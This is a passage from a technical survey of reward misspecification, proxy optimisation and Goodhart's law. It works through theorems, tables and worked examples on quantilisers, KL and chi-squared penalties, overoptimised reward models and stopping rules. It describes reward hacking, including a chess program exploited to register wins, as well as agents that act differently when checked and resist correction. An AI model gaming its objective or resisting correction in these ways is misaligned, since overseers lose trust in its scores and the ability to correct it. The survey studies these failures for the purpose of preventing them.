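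*Correlated Proxies* by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describes a mismatch of this kind in a traffic simulation where a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The intended objective is short total commuting time, and the specified objective is high average speed. The two correlate well when the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do. But training on speed alone produced cars that blocked the slip roads, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone else waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so a sample of ordinary driving contains almost no evidence that S scores it too highly.

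### Fixing the coverage in advance

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, a method that sets C before anyone knows where S is wrong. The designer picks a share q, ranks the outputs that μ would produce by S, and samples from the top share q in proportion to their probabilities under μ. Each output in the top share becomes 1/q times as likely as under μ, and the others are never chosen, so C is 1/q.

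No policy with this coverage has a higher J_S than the quantiliser. If Π contains only policies with this coverage, the quantiliser's O is 0 and its T is at most ε/q.

Choosing q means trading off the specified score against the possible error. Suppose the scores on S are normal under μ, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.01.

| Share q | C | Average S | Largest error | Guaranteed J_U |
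|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average S by almost a point but doesn't change the guarantee. At 0.1%, the guarantee is worse than any plausible average under μ.

A quantiliser's safety also depends on its reference distribution. If μ leads to a disaster once in 10,000 outputs, a quantiliser with q = 1% may cause one as often as once in 100. When an agent acts repeatedly, the ratios multiply. A policy that is at most twice as likely as μ to take any single action can be 1,024 times as likely to take a particular sequence of ten.

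### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use the *occupancy measure* instead of whole sequences. This is the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Averaging the reward over this measure gives the policy's average reward per step, so the earlier bounds apply with state-action pairs in place of outputs.

Their theorem starts from the correlation r between the two rewards under a reference policy, which must be positive. Let Δ_S be the amount by which π beats the reference policy on S, divided by the standard deviation of S under the reference policy, and define Δ_U in the same way. If π never does anything that the reference policy never does, then:

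Δ_U ≥ (Δ_S − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

The proof reuses the chi-squared step. We rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the rescaled U from the rescaled S. The difference has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r², so moving from the reference policy to π can raise its mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

For example, suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and π improves S by 0.9 standard deviations. U then improves by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. Rescaling S doesn't change this result.

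The theorem compares π with the reference policy, not the best policy, so it bounds T only if the designers can also bound the reference policy's own shortfall. Laidlaw and colleagues prove as a corollary that π's total error is at most that shortfall minus the guaranteed improvement. They also prove that the guarantee can be useless. For any r strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, yet the lower bound is never above 0.

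Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over every true reward that has the given correlation:

Δ_U ≥ rΔ_S − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − Δ_S²)

The improvement in S accounts for part of the divergence between the policies, so less is left to lower the part of U that doesn't correlate with S. In the example, this gives 0.72 − 0.26 = 0.46, compared with 0.375 from the original theorem.

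### Testing the guarantee

The theorem suggests training on S minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdown policy and insulin dosing, and in a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. They also trained a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger one as U.

They compared a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures with one on action distributions (the probabilities of the agent's actions in each state). The table gives the median of U over five runs. The traffic and insulin values are in thousands.

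| Environment | Reference policy | S with no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not run |

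Training on S without a penalty made U worse than under the reference policy in all five environments. Adding the occupancy penalty improved U in all five, although in the pandemic simulation the improvement was only about a ninth of that from training on U.

The insulin simulation shows why a penalty on actions can fail. S included the cost of insulin, so the agent learned to give slightly less each time. Each dose was close to what the reference policy would have given, but over many doses the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, the two penalties are the same because each response is a single choice that does not affect later prompts.

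Current chatbot training normally uses a KL penalty, which scored 16.81 here against 16.94 for chi-squared. That difference is smaller than the spread between KL runs. The chatbot's U was only another reward model, and the researchers found that enough training could exploit it too.

Liu and colleagues point out that these results used the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a team cannot measure during training. They also found that policies trained with this method still reached states and actions that the reference policy never visits, which the theorem does not cover. The method estimates the divergence with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and this network was undertrained. Training it longer greatly reduced visits to these states and actions.

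Their own method trains directly for the worst case and had better worst-case scores in every environment, which is partly to be expected because the score matches the training objective. They also left runs out of the worst-case average when a policy reached behaviour that the reference policy never showed, and reported the frequency of those runs separately. No finite worst case exists for such behaviour, so a reader has to consider both the average and the frequency.

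### Checking many requirements

The remedies so far keep the policy near μ. Another remedy is to test the policy on more than one μ. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces the single specified objective with a collection of requirements, each with its own loss, its own distribution of test cases and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed.

The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. A model's average score can improve because it predicts ordinary driving slightly better, even as it becomes much worse at rare hazards. A separate requirement tested only on hazards reveals this failure, however rare hazards are on the road. Better prediction of ordinary driving can't compensate for the failure, because lowering a loss that is already below its threshold doesn't improve the result.

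Testing then checks whether a model that meets its training requirements also meets new ones. A team might want 95% confidence that the model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of requirements, where all losses are between 0 and 1. According to one of their theorems, the team can get this confidence by drawing 120 new requirements at random, testing 35 fresh cases for each, and accepting the model only if it passes all 120.

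With 35 cases, a test detects a violation of more than 0.1 at least half the time. If more than 5% of requirements had such violations, each test would fail with a probability of at least 0.025, and all 120 would pass with a probability of at most about 0.05. If at most 5% of requirements have such violations, a model that passes exceeds its thresholds by at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 on average.

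Measuring the amount of misalignment takes much more evidence than certifying that it is rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a *mis-alignment gap*, the average squared violation on all requirements minus the average on the training requirements. Their simplest method for estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence needs about 14,000 new requirements. They prove that the number any method needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

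These guarantees hold for a model that the team fixed before drawing the test requirements, and only for the distribution those requirements came from. If the people who wrote the requirements never thought of blocked slip roads, the car can pass every test and still block them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this and leave open how many training requirements a model needs before we can expect it to meet new ones.

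### Uninformative feedback on rare cases

Even a sample that includes the right cases may be weak evidence about U if people judge those cases unreliably. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives a lower bound on the resulting loss. It assumes that a share α of cases is hard and that two candidates for the intended objective differ only on those cases. When people compare two actions, their label favours one of them with probability ½ + ε on a hard case (ε here is the bias of the labels) and with probability ½ on any other case. Acting on the wrong objective incurs a loss of γ.

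After n cases, every learner has an expected loss under at least one of the two objectives of at least:

(γ/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε)

The quantity κ is the KL divergence between the labels that the two objectives would produce on a hard case. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, κ is 0.081, so nακ reaches 1 only after about 1,230 cases. The bound is 0.09γ at that point and 0.004γ after 5,000 cases. This bound shrinks exponentially as feedback accumulates, although the paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins".

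The proof sums the divergence over the cases. Only hard cases contribute, and there are nα of them on average, so the total is at most nακ. By a standard inequality, any test between the two objectives then errs with probability at least ¼exp(−nακ), and each error adds a loss of γ.

Three parts of the argument need repair. The most serious is the rule for labels. As printed, a label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε under one objective and ½ − ε under the other. But the better action also switches between the objectives, so the labels have the same distribution under both, and no amount of feedback would help distinguish them. The value of κ is right only if labels favour the better action with probability ½ + ε under both objectives, which makes them noisy but not systematically wrong.

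The paper also describes n as the number of labels, but the proof counts the cases the learner sees. A learner that could wait for hard cases and ask only about those would gain κ from every label and reach an exponent of 1 after about 12 labels. γ is also defined under only one objective, and a third action might do fairly well under both objectives. The last step and its factor of ¼ are correct if there are two actions whose rewards swap between the objectives.

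With these repairs the result is sound, and it suggests spending effort on flagging hard cases. Gaikwad shows that if someone can flag them, a majority vote over their labels soon identifies the objective. In the example, reducing the expected loss to γ/10 takes about 115 labels, but the team has to look through about 11,500 cases to find that many hard ones. The working paper has placeholders for its figures and no experimental results.

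In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) derives a lower bound on expected loss that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose a person wants one of M equally likely options, and their feedback can carry at most C bits of information about which one. If the loss is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a correct one, the expected loss is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂M. With 1,024 options and 4 bits of feedback, the bound is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

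The two results are compatible because Cao allows one feedback signal for each thing wanted, while in Gaikwad's setting every label concerns the same unknown objective. Several independent signals about the same wish could raise the 4 bits, but labels about other people's wishes don't. Asking one person to repeat a judgement would not help if the information was already missing from it.

### Checking the deployed policy itself

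Once π̂ exists, the team can sample its outputs and estimate D(π̂) without any coverage factor. Suppose automated tests score a coding model, so that S is 1 if a program passes and U is 1 if it works. A program can pass every test but fail on other inputs, in which case S is too high. Tests can also reject a correct program, for instance because they require an output format that the task never mentioned, and S is then too low.

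The model passes 600 of 1,000 tasks. Reviewers examine 100 of the passing programs and find 15 faulty, then examine 100 of the failing ones and find 10 that work. The estimate of J_U is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55, so D(π̂) is about −0.05. Wrongly passed programs make up 9% of the total and wrongly failed ones 4%. These errors partly cancel in D, but they add up in the mean absolute error, which is 0.13.

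Using the bound T ≤ O + D(π_U) − D(π̂) still requires an estimate of D(π_U). Suppose π_U would write only working programs. The tests reject about 7% of the current model's working programs (0.04 out of 0.55). If they would reject the same share of π_U's programs, D(π_U) is 0.07 and T is at most O + 0.12. O is at most 0.4, since no policy can pass more than 100% of the tasks, so T is at most 0.52, compared with its actual value of 0.45.

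A team that reviewed only the passing programs would have no estimate of D(π_U). Reviewing the failures as well gives an estimate, but it relies on the tests treating π_U's programs the same way they treat the current model's. If π_U solved many tasks in ways that the test writers hadn't expected, the tests might reject 30% of its programs. The bound would then be O + 0.35, and the team might see no sign of this in the current model's programs.

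## What stronger optimisation does to the total

The bounds on T add the optimisation gap O to a difference between discrepancies. Training harder can shrink O, but it also changes the deployed policy π̂, and therefore D(π̂). Training favours policies with a high J_S, which a policy can have because it is good or because S overrates it.

### Choosing from many candidates

Suppose a team has 100 candidate policies and deploys the one with the highest J_S. Among the candidates, J_U and the error in S (J_S − J_U, or −D) are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chosen policy has an expected J_S of about 3.55 but an expected J_U of 1.77. Choosing by J_U would raise the expected J_U to 2.51.

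All three numbers follow from the largest of 100 standard normal values, which averages 2.51. J_S is the sum of two standard normal variables, J_U and the error, so its standard deviation is √2 and its largest value averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. J_U and the error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. D therefore averages −1.77 for the candidate with the highest J_S, although it averages 0 over all candidates.

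Now suppose the team draws a random sample from 10,000 candidates and picks the best by J_S. A larger sample means stronger optimisation.

| Candidates tested | O | Overrating, −D(π̂) | Bound, O + D(π_U) − D(π̂) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45 | 0 | 5.45 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 3.27 | 1.09 | 4.36 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 3.67 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 2.29 | 3.15 | 1.56 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1.13 |

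These are averages, and D(π_U) averages 0 because the error is independent of J_U. Testing every candidate instead of one lowers O by 5.45 but T by only 2.72, because S then overrates the deployed policy by 2.72 more. The remaining 1.13 of T is N.

### How much a lower O is worth

In this example each point off O takes half a point off T. In general the rate depends on how U and S vary together among the outputs of the current policy. Suppose optimisation of strength λ multiplies the reference probability of each output x by exp(λS(x)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is the policy that maximises J_S minus a KL penalty of strength 1/λ. Gaikwad includes a formula for how averages change under this kind of weighting. Applied to outputs, it says that J_U changes at the rate Cov(U, S) as λ rises, and J_S at the rate Var(S), where both are measured under the current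 policy. Dividing one by the other gives:

**fall in T per point off O = Cov(U, S)/Var(S)**

The right-hand side is the slope of the line that best predicts U from S. If the slope is 0, a small amount of further training achieves nothing. If it is negative, lowering O raises T, which is *overoptimisation*. A team can estimate the slope by sampling outputs from the current policy and asking people to score them, but the estimate applies only to the next small step of training.

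### Errors with heavy tails

The slope can be positive at first and negative later. This is one form of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models optimisation as keeping only the candidates with the highest S and making the selection ever stricter. In this model, the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of a large error falls as its size grows.

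All but one of their theorems assume that the error is independent of U. This assumption alone guarantees that the result is no worse on average than picking at random, although errors can still undo the gains from optimisation. If the team keeps candidates that score at least m on S, a candidate worth u is kept when its error is at least m − u. The chance of this never falls as u rises, so the average U of the kept candidates can't be lower than the average of all candidates.

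| Distribution of U | Distribution of the error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Average U levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Average U keeps rising, while its correlation with S among the survivors falls slowly to 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Average U rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation among the survivors approaches 1 |
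| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation among the survivors becomes negative |

Under a power law, the density of large values falls as a power of their size. The theorems require powers above 3, so that the variances are finite.

As an example of the third row, suppose the error is at least 0.1 and exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³. S and U then have a correlation of 0.96. For any threshold m of 1.1 or more, the survivors' average U is m/(2m − 1). This average is 0.92 if the team keeps the top 5% of candidates, 0.67 if it keeps one in 2,700, and 0.56 if it keeps one in 89,000, which is close to the 0.5 it would get by picking at random.

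The reversal happens because a power-law error that passes a threshold exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. A candidate with a low U needs a larger error to survive, so if it survives, it tends to overshoot by more. The survivors with the highest S therefore mostly have a low U.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if ρ is the correlation before selection, keeping a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is 30% in the example, but U peaks when the team keeps about 8%, so the rule is only a rough warning. The reversal can also come very late. In one of their calculations with two power laws, the correlation turned negative only among the top one in four million.

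### Errors that depend on the intended value

The remaining theorem drops the independence assumption, and the outcome is much worse. U is never above 0, and the error has a mean of 0 and the same variance at every level of U, but its tail is slightly thicker where U is lower. As selection gets stricter, the average U among those selected falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance at every level of U would not reveal the problem.

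El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown them. S underestimates how quickly this happens. S and U had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The best version scored 56,539 on U, while the version with the highest S scored 986 on U. For that version, O is 0 but T is 98% of the best attainable score on U.

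Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the normal case to errors that depend on U. Let a be the variance of U, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For large m, the average U of candidates with S above m is approximately:

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

In the opening example a = b = 1 and c = 0, which gives m/2. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a > b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The example doesn't meet that assumption, but the formula still applies because it needs only a + c to be positive. They call the result *benign* because U keeps rising even as its correlation with S among the survivors goes to 0. In the opening example the correlation is 0.71 overall and only 0.30 among the top 1%, but the average U in that top 1% is 1.88.

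According to the paper's abstract, dependence does not change the nature of the effect when tails are light, but this is true only under the variance condition. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of S lowers the expected U by a quarter of a point, even though both distributions are normal and so light-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed error whose large values occur mostly where U, which is never negative, is close to 0. The average U of candidates above a threshold m then falls towards 0 like (h/m)^(b−1), where h is the smallest possible error and b is now the power in the error's distribution. A larger b means a lighter tail and a faster fall, so they conclude that lighter tails make matters worse here. That conclusion depends on measuring optimisation by the threshold. The share of candidates above m is also about (h/m)^(b−1), so the top one in a million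 have an average U of about one millionth whether b is 3 or 4. When the same share of candidates is selected, the tail makes almost no difference, and the harm comes from the dependence between the error and U.

### KL penalties

Chatbot training normally includes a KL penalty, but the earlier KL bound on the discrepancy assumed light-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen when errors are not light-tailed.

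A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually lies above every decaying exponential curve. If S is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high J_S while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to 0. For example, suppose S exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A new policy behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces outputs that score above 10,000. J_S rises by about 15 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. If U lies between 0 and 1, J_U changes by at most 0.001.

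This result does not require independence. It applies to language models because each word adds to the text in a predictable way and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not establish whether training would find such a policy. Capping S removes its heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues note that this can introduce a new error if U is also heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

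They also prove that if U and the error are independent and light-tailed, and U has no upper limit, J_U grows without limit as the penalty weakens. With independence, the factor exp(λS) splits into exp(λU) and exp(λ × error), so U ends up with exactly the distribution it would have if the team had optimised U itself with the same penalty. (The tails need to be lighter than every exponential, which is slightly stronger than the stated condition. Otherwise a weak penalty leaves no best policy.)

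Two more theorems replace the penalty with a minimum score on S, and both assume independence. If the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and the tail of U is thinner by more than a factor of t, then as the minimum rises, the average U of the outputs that meet it returns to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and U has no upper limit, the average U of the outputs that meet the minimum grows without limit.

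Kwa and colleagues show by example that light tails are not enough without independence. U is standard normal, and the error is 0 except where U is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Almost every output with a very high S then comes from the noisy region, so U stops improving. The limit of the average U is 1, not 0 as they state, because outputs at the top of the noisy region need the smallest error to reach a very high S. If the noisy region ran from −2 to −1 instead, the limit would be −1, below the average of 0 from picking at random.

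To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts looked roughly normal, and tests on random token strings showed no clear heavy tail. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A chatbot that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13.35 nats, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, it could instead restrict itself to the best-scoring 1 in 600,000 of its normal outputs. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed S suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

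### Overoptimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. The gold model's scores served as U. They had it label pairs of texts, trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as S, and optimised language models against S, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest S.

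Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold score followed these curves, with different values of α and β for each:

- Best of n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less steep.

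If U and the error were independent standard normals, the policy with a KL penalty would have J_U = d exactly, with no decline. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from dependence or heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they acknowledge that other reward models may have heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues' gold model was itself a trained model, so their coefficients don't show how quickly human approval would fall.

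### Stopping before the decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for stopping optimisation before U can start to fall. The paper represents each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted time the policy spends taking each action in each state. Each policy is then a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction in which its score rises. θ is the angle between the directions of U and S, after removing the parts of the rewards that don't affect how policies rank.

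If θ is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the direction of S also raises U. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can't go any further in that direction and has to slide along the face. The new direction still raises S, but it may lower U.

Let φ be the angle between a step and the direction of S. In the worst case, the angle between the step and the direction of U is φ + θ, so U cannot fall as long as this is at most 90 degrees. The rule is therefore to continue only while:

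gain in S per unit of change in occupancy ≥ sin θ × steepest possible gain

Training stops when the gain drops below 17% of the steepest possible gain for θ = 10 degrees, 50% for θ = 30 degrees, and 87% for θ = 60 degrees. If the gains shrink steadily during training, this stopping point also has the best worst-case U of any point on the path.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, random environments and decision trees. They made each S by blending U with a second random reward. Without the rule, U rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to prevent a fall for every possible U within the angle θ. Preventing a fall in U is a weaker guarantee than keeping T small.

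The rule needs an upper limit on θ. If the team sets the limit too low, the rule can allow as much harm as training without it, while too high a limit is still safe but stops training earlier. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, which raises the same coverage problems as any other estimate of the error. Estimating occupancy measures in large environments also takes a lot of resources. The slope test described earlier does not need θ, but it requires new judgements of U throughout training.

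### Omitted features

There may be no useful bound left if S omits something that competes for resources with the things it rewards. Suppose the delivery robot's battery can supply 10 units of power, divided between speed x and careful handling y. Let U be √x + √y and S be √x alone. The robot starts with half its power unused.

| Stage | Speed | Care | O | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 2.16 | 1.47 |
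| Speed takes the unused power | 6 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Speed takes all the power | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |

While there is unused power, raising S takes none away from careful handling, and T falls almost to 0. After that, each gain in speed requires moving power from careful handling. Moving the last unit adds only 0.16 to √x but removes 1 from √y. If careful handling contributed ln y instead of √y, U would fall without limit as y approached 0, and no finite bound on T could hold.

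Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives conditions under which every objective that omits an attribute leads to a catastrophic result when an agent optimises it far enough. A short trial can mislead, because the same objective produces a nearly perfect policy before it does harm, as the second row of the table shows.

### Objectives that pass a test and still fail

Including every attribute does not solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting where researchers test an agent's objective against human values and deploy the agent only if the two are close enough. For three such tests, it examines whether an objective can pass and still be catastrophic, meaning that any sufficiently powerful optimiser of it reduces expected human value to its minimum.

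The first applies to a finite world in which people and the agent score every state from 0 to 1. The agent passes if the two scores differ in no more than a given share of states. If people give no state a full score of 1, a single difference is enough for catastrophe, because the agent can give a 1 to the worst state. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches and so chooses among four states. It agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

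If people do give some states a 1 and use at least three different scores, a catastrophic objective has to misjudge all of the perfect states and at least one other state. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, a test that allows differences in fewer than 101 states rules out catastrophic objectives. But an objective counts as catastrophic only if every optimiser ends up at the minimum. An objective that gives a 1 to the perfect states and also to the worst state would pass the test, and an agent that broke the tie badly would choose the worst state. N, calculated with the worst of the tied policies, would be as large as possible.

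The second test applies to a continuous world where both sets of scores change smoothly and cover the full range from 0 to 1. To pass, the two sets must have only a small probability, under a sampling distribution, of differing by more than a given tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic objective passes however strict the test is. The main step of the proof adds a spike at the worst state that is too narrow for the test to exclude.

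Limiting optimisation changes this conclusion. Suppose that, under the sampling distribution, the scores differ by more than 0.01 with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and that no available policy is more than 100 times as likely as that distribution to reach any set of states. Small differences then add at most 2 × 0.01 to the bound on T, and large ones add at most 100 × 0.0001, so T ≤ O + 0.03. Without the limit on policies, T could be 1.

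The third test requires the agent's objective to rise with every attribute that people value, though it may weight them differently than people do. An agent that optimises such an objective perfectly ends up on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove that, when attributes are bounded, such an objective can bring human value down to a given level if and only if some point on the frontier has value that low.

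This also bounds N, which is at most the difference in U between the best and worst points on the frontier. For the robot with 10 units of power, the frontier consists of every division that uses all the power. U ranges from 3.16 to 4.47 on this frontier, so N is at most 1.31. If S is √x + 0.1√y, the robot gives 99% of its power to speed and N is 1.01, not much better than the 1.31 that would result if S omitted careful handling.

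The theorems prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but they do not show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say the spike is not a natural objective, and they expect most natural objectives to be well aligned if the test is strict. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training produces, and their model does not include one.

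### The argument for a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue for a general limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Trained models do not fully satisfy their objectives, and the objectives do not fully capture what developers want.
2. The results on tails show that optimising an imperfect objective can become harmful past some breaking point.
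3. Nobody can write down the intended objective, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point beforehand.
4. An error with a thinner tail than the intended value would avoid the harm, but this is unlikely for a general-purpose system, because its objective leaves so many dimensions unconstrained. Harm is therefore the plausible default.
5. Capable agents benefit from staying in operation and resisting correction whatever their goals are, so the harm could include an irreversible loss of control.

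The move from the third step to the fourth is the weakest part. Not knowing where the breaking point is, or whether there is one, does not make harm more likely than not. The move therefore depends on the claim about dimensions, but adding dimensions does not by itself make a tail thicker. The sum of 100 independent normal errors, each with variance 0.01, has the same distribution as a single standard normal error. A heavy tail requires at least one heavy-tailed dimension or errors that grow together.

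A thinner tail is not necessary either. If U is standard normal and the error is an independent normal with a standard deviation of 2, expected U still rises by 0.2 for every point of S, even though the error has the thicker tail. The theorems in which U falls below the average of all candidates rely on dependence between U and the error. Such dependence is plausible and may explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, but Maier and colleagues do not argue for it.

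The available frequencies don't establish how often more optimisation makes U worse. U fell in 19.3% of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, which used artificial rewards in small environments. U ended up worse than under the reference policy in all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, but they had chosen those environments to study reward hacking. Maier and colleagues cite reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess program to register wins against an opponent they could not beat. This example shows that a model can score well on S while failing at U, but it doesn't provide a frequency.

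Even if nobody can predict where the breaking point is, people may be able to detect it when training reaches it. If they can judge the current policy's outputs, a falling slope of U on S gives warning. The warning fails if the outputs are too complex to judge, if the agent behaves differently when people are checking, or if the first serious failure is irreversible.

Irreversibility is a stronger argument for a limit than the claim about defaults. Suppose another round of training gains 1 point if all goes well and loses 1,000 if it passes the breaking point. Stopping is better if the probability of passing it is more than about 0.1%. A developer could therefore accept the case for a limit while believing harm is unlikely, though the conclusion then depends on how likely and how bad a loss of control would be.

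Choosing where to set the limit is also difficult. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, but nobody can locate the point from which that margin would be measured. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues sets a definite stopping point by assuming a limit on θ, and a quantiliser needs an estimate of the average error under its reference distribution, so both require the developer to know something about the error. Maier and colleagues also suggest restricting what the model can represent. This removes policies from Π, but not necessarily the ones S overrates most.

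## Assigning an observed failure to one gap or the other

When a deployed agent misbehaves, its designers have to decide whether to train it better or change the objective they train it on. The basic test is to score the observed behaviour by S in the situation where it occurred. The fault lies in the specification if S is high and U is low, and in the optimisation if S is low.

A score on S is "high" or "low" only relative to some other score. The best attainable score would do, but it is usually unknown. The score of the behaviour the designers wanted in that situation is more practical, because they can often describe that behaviour and score it. If the observed behaviour scores at least as high as the wanted behaviour, better optimisation of S gives no reason to expect the wanted behaviour. If it scores lower, and the wanted behaviour was available to the agent, O in that situation is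 at least the difference between the two scores.

For example, the racing robot delivers in 5 minutes and scores 25 on S, while the careful delivery its owner wanted takes 12 minutes and scores 18. Racing scores higher, so if the racing robot breaks a parcel, the test attributes the damage to the specification. A robot that takes the careful route but gets lost and arrives after 20 minutes scores 10. Its O is at least 8, the shortfall from the careful delivery's score, and is actually 15 because racing would have scored 25. The owner should average scores over several runs before applying the test.

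### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. Most people take the aim of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

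According to OpenAI, the agent scored more by circling than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. S therefore ranks circling above the wanted behaviour, so the fault is in the specification. The 20% alone doesn't show this, because the human players may have raced badly. If U requires a normal finish, N must also be positive, because the highest-scoring policy scores at least as much as the agent and so can't be one that simply completes the course.

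O may still be above zero, because OpenAI gives no maximum score and a higher-scoring circuit may exist. If human players averaged 100 points, the agent scored 120 and the best possible policy scored 150, O would be 30, and closing that gap would not make the boat finish the race.

DeepMind (2020) also attributes the failure to the specification. It describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Potential-based shaping would not have changed the optimal policy, because it adds the same total to every policy's score, whereas these targets give points again on every lap. The claim about the optimal policy goes slightly beyond OpenAI's evidence, which shows that circling scores higher than finishing the race normally but not that circling is optimal.

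OpenAI suggested three remedies: imitating human players, having people evaluate the boat's runs, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. All three change what the agent learns from, in line with the diagnosis. The third is risky because, if the other games penalise driving off the road only lightly, the inferred reward may not penalise it in a setting where it is dangerous.

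### When S has no agreed value

In CoastRunners the game supplied a value of S for whatever the boat did. Other rewards have no obvious value outside training. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, by Richard Ngo, sorts an agent's behaviour in a new environment into four types:

- incompetent behaviour, which is a failure of capability
- competent and desirable behaviour
- competent but undesirable behaviour that earns a high reward, which is an outer alignment failure
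- competent but undesirable behaviour that earns a low reward, which is an inner alignment failure

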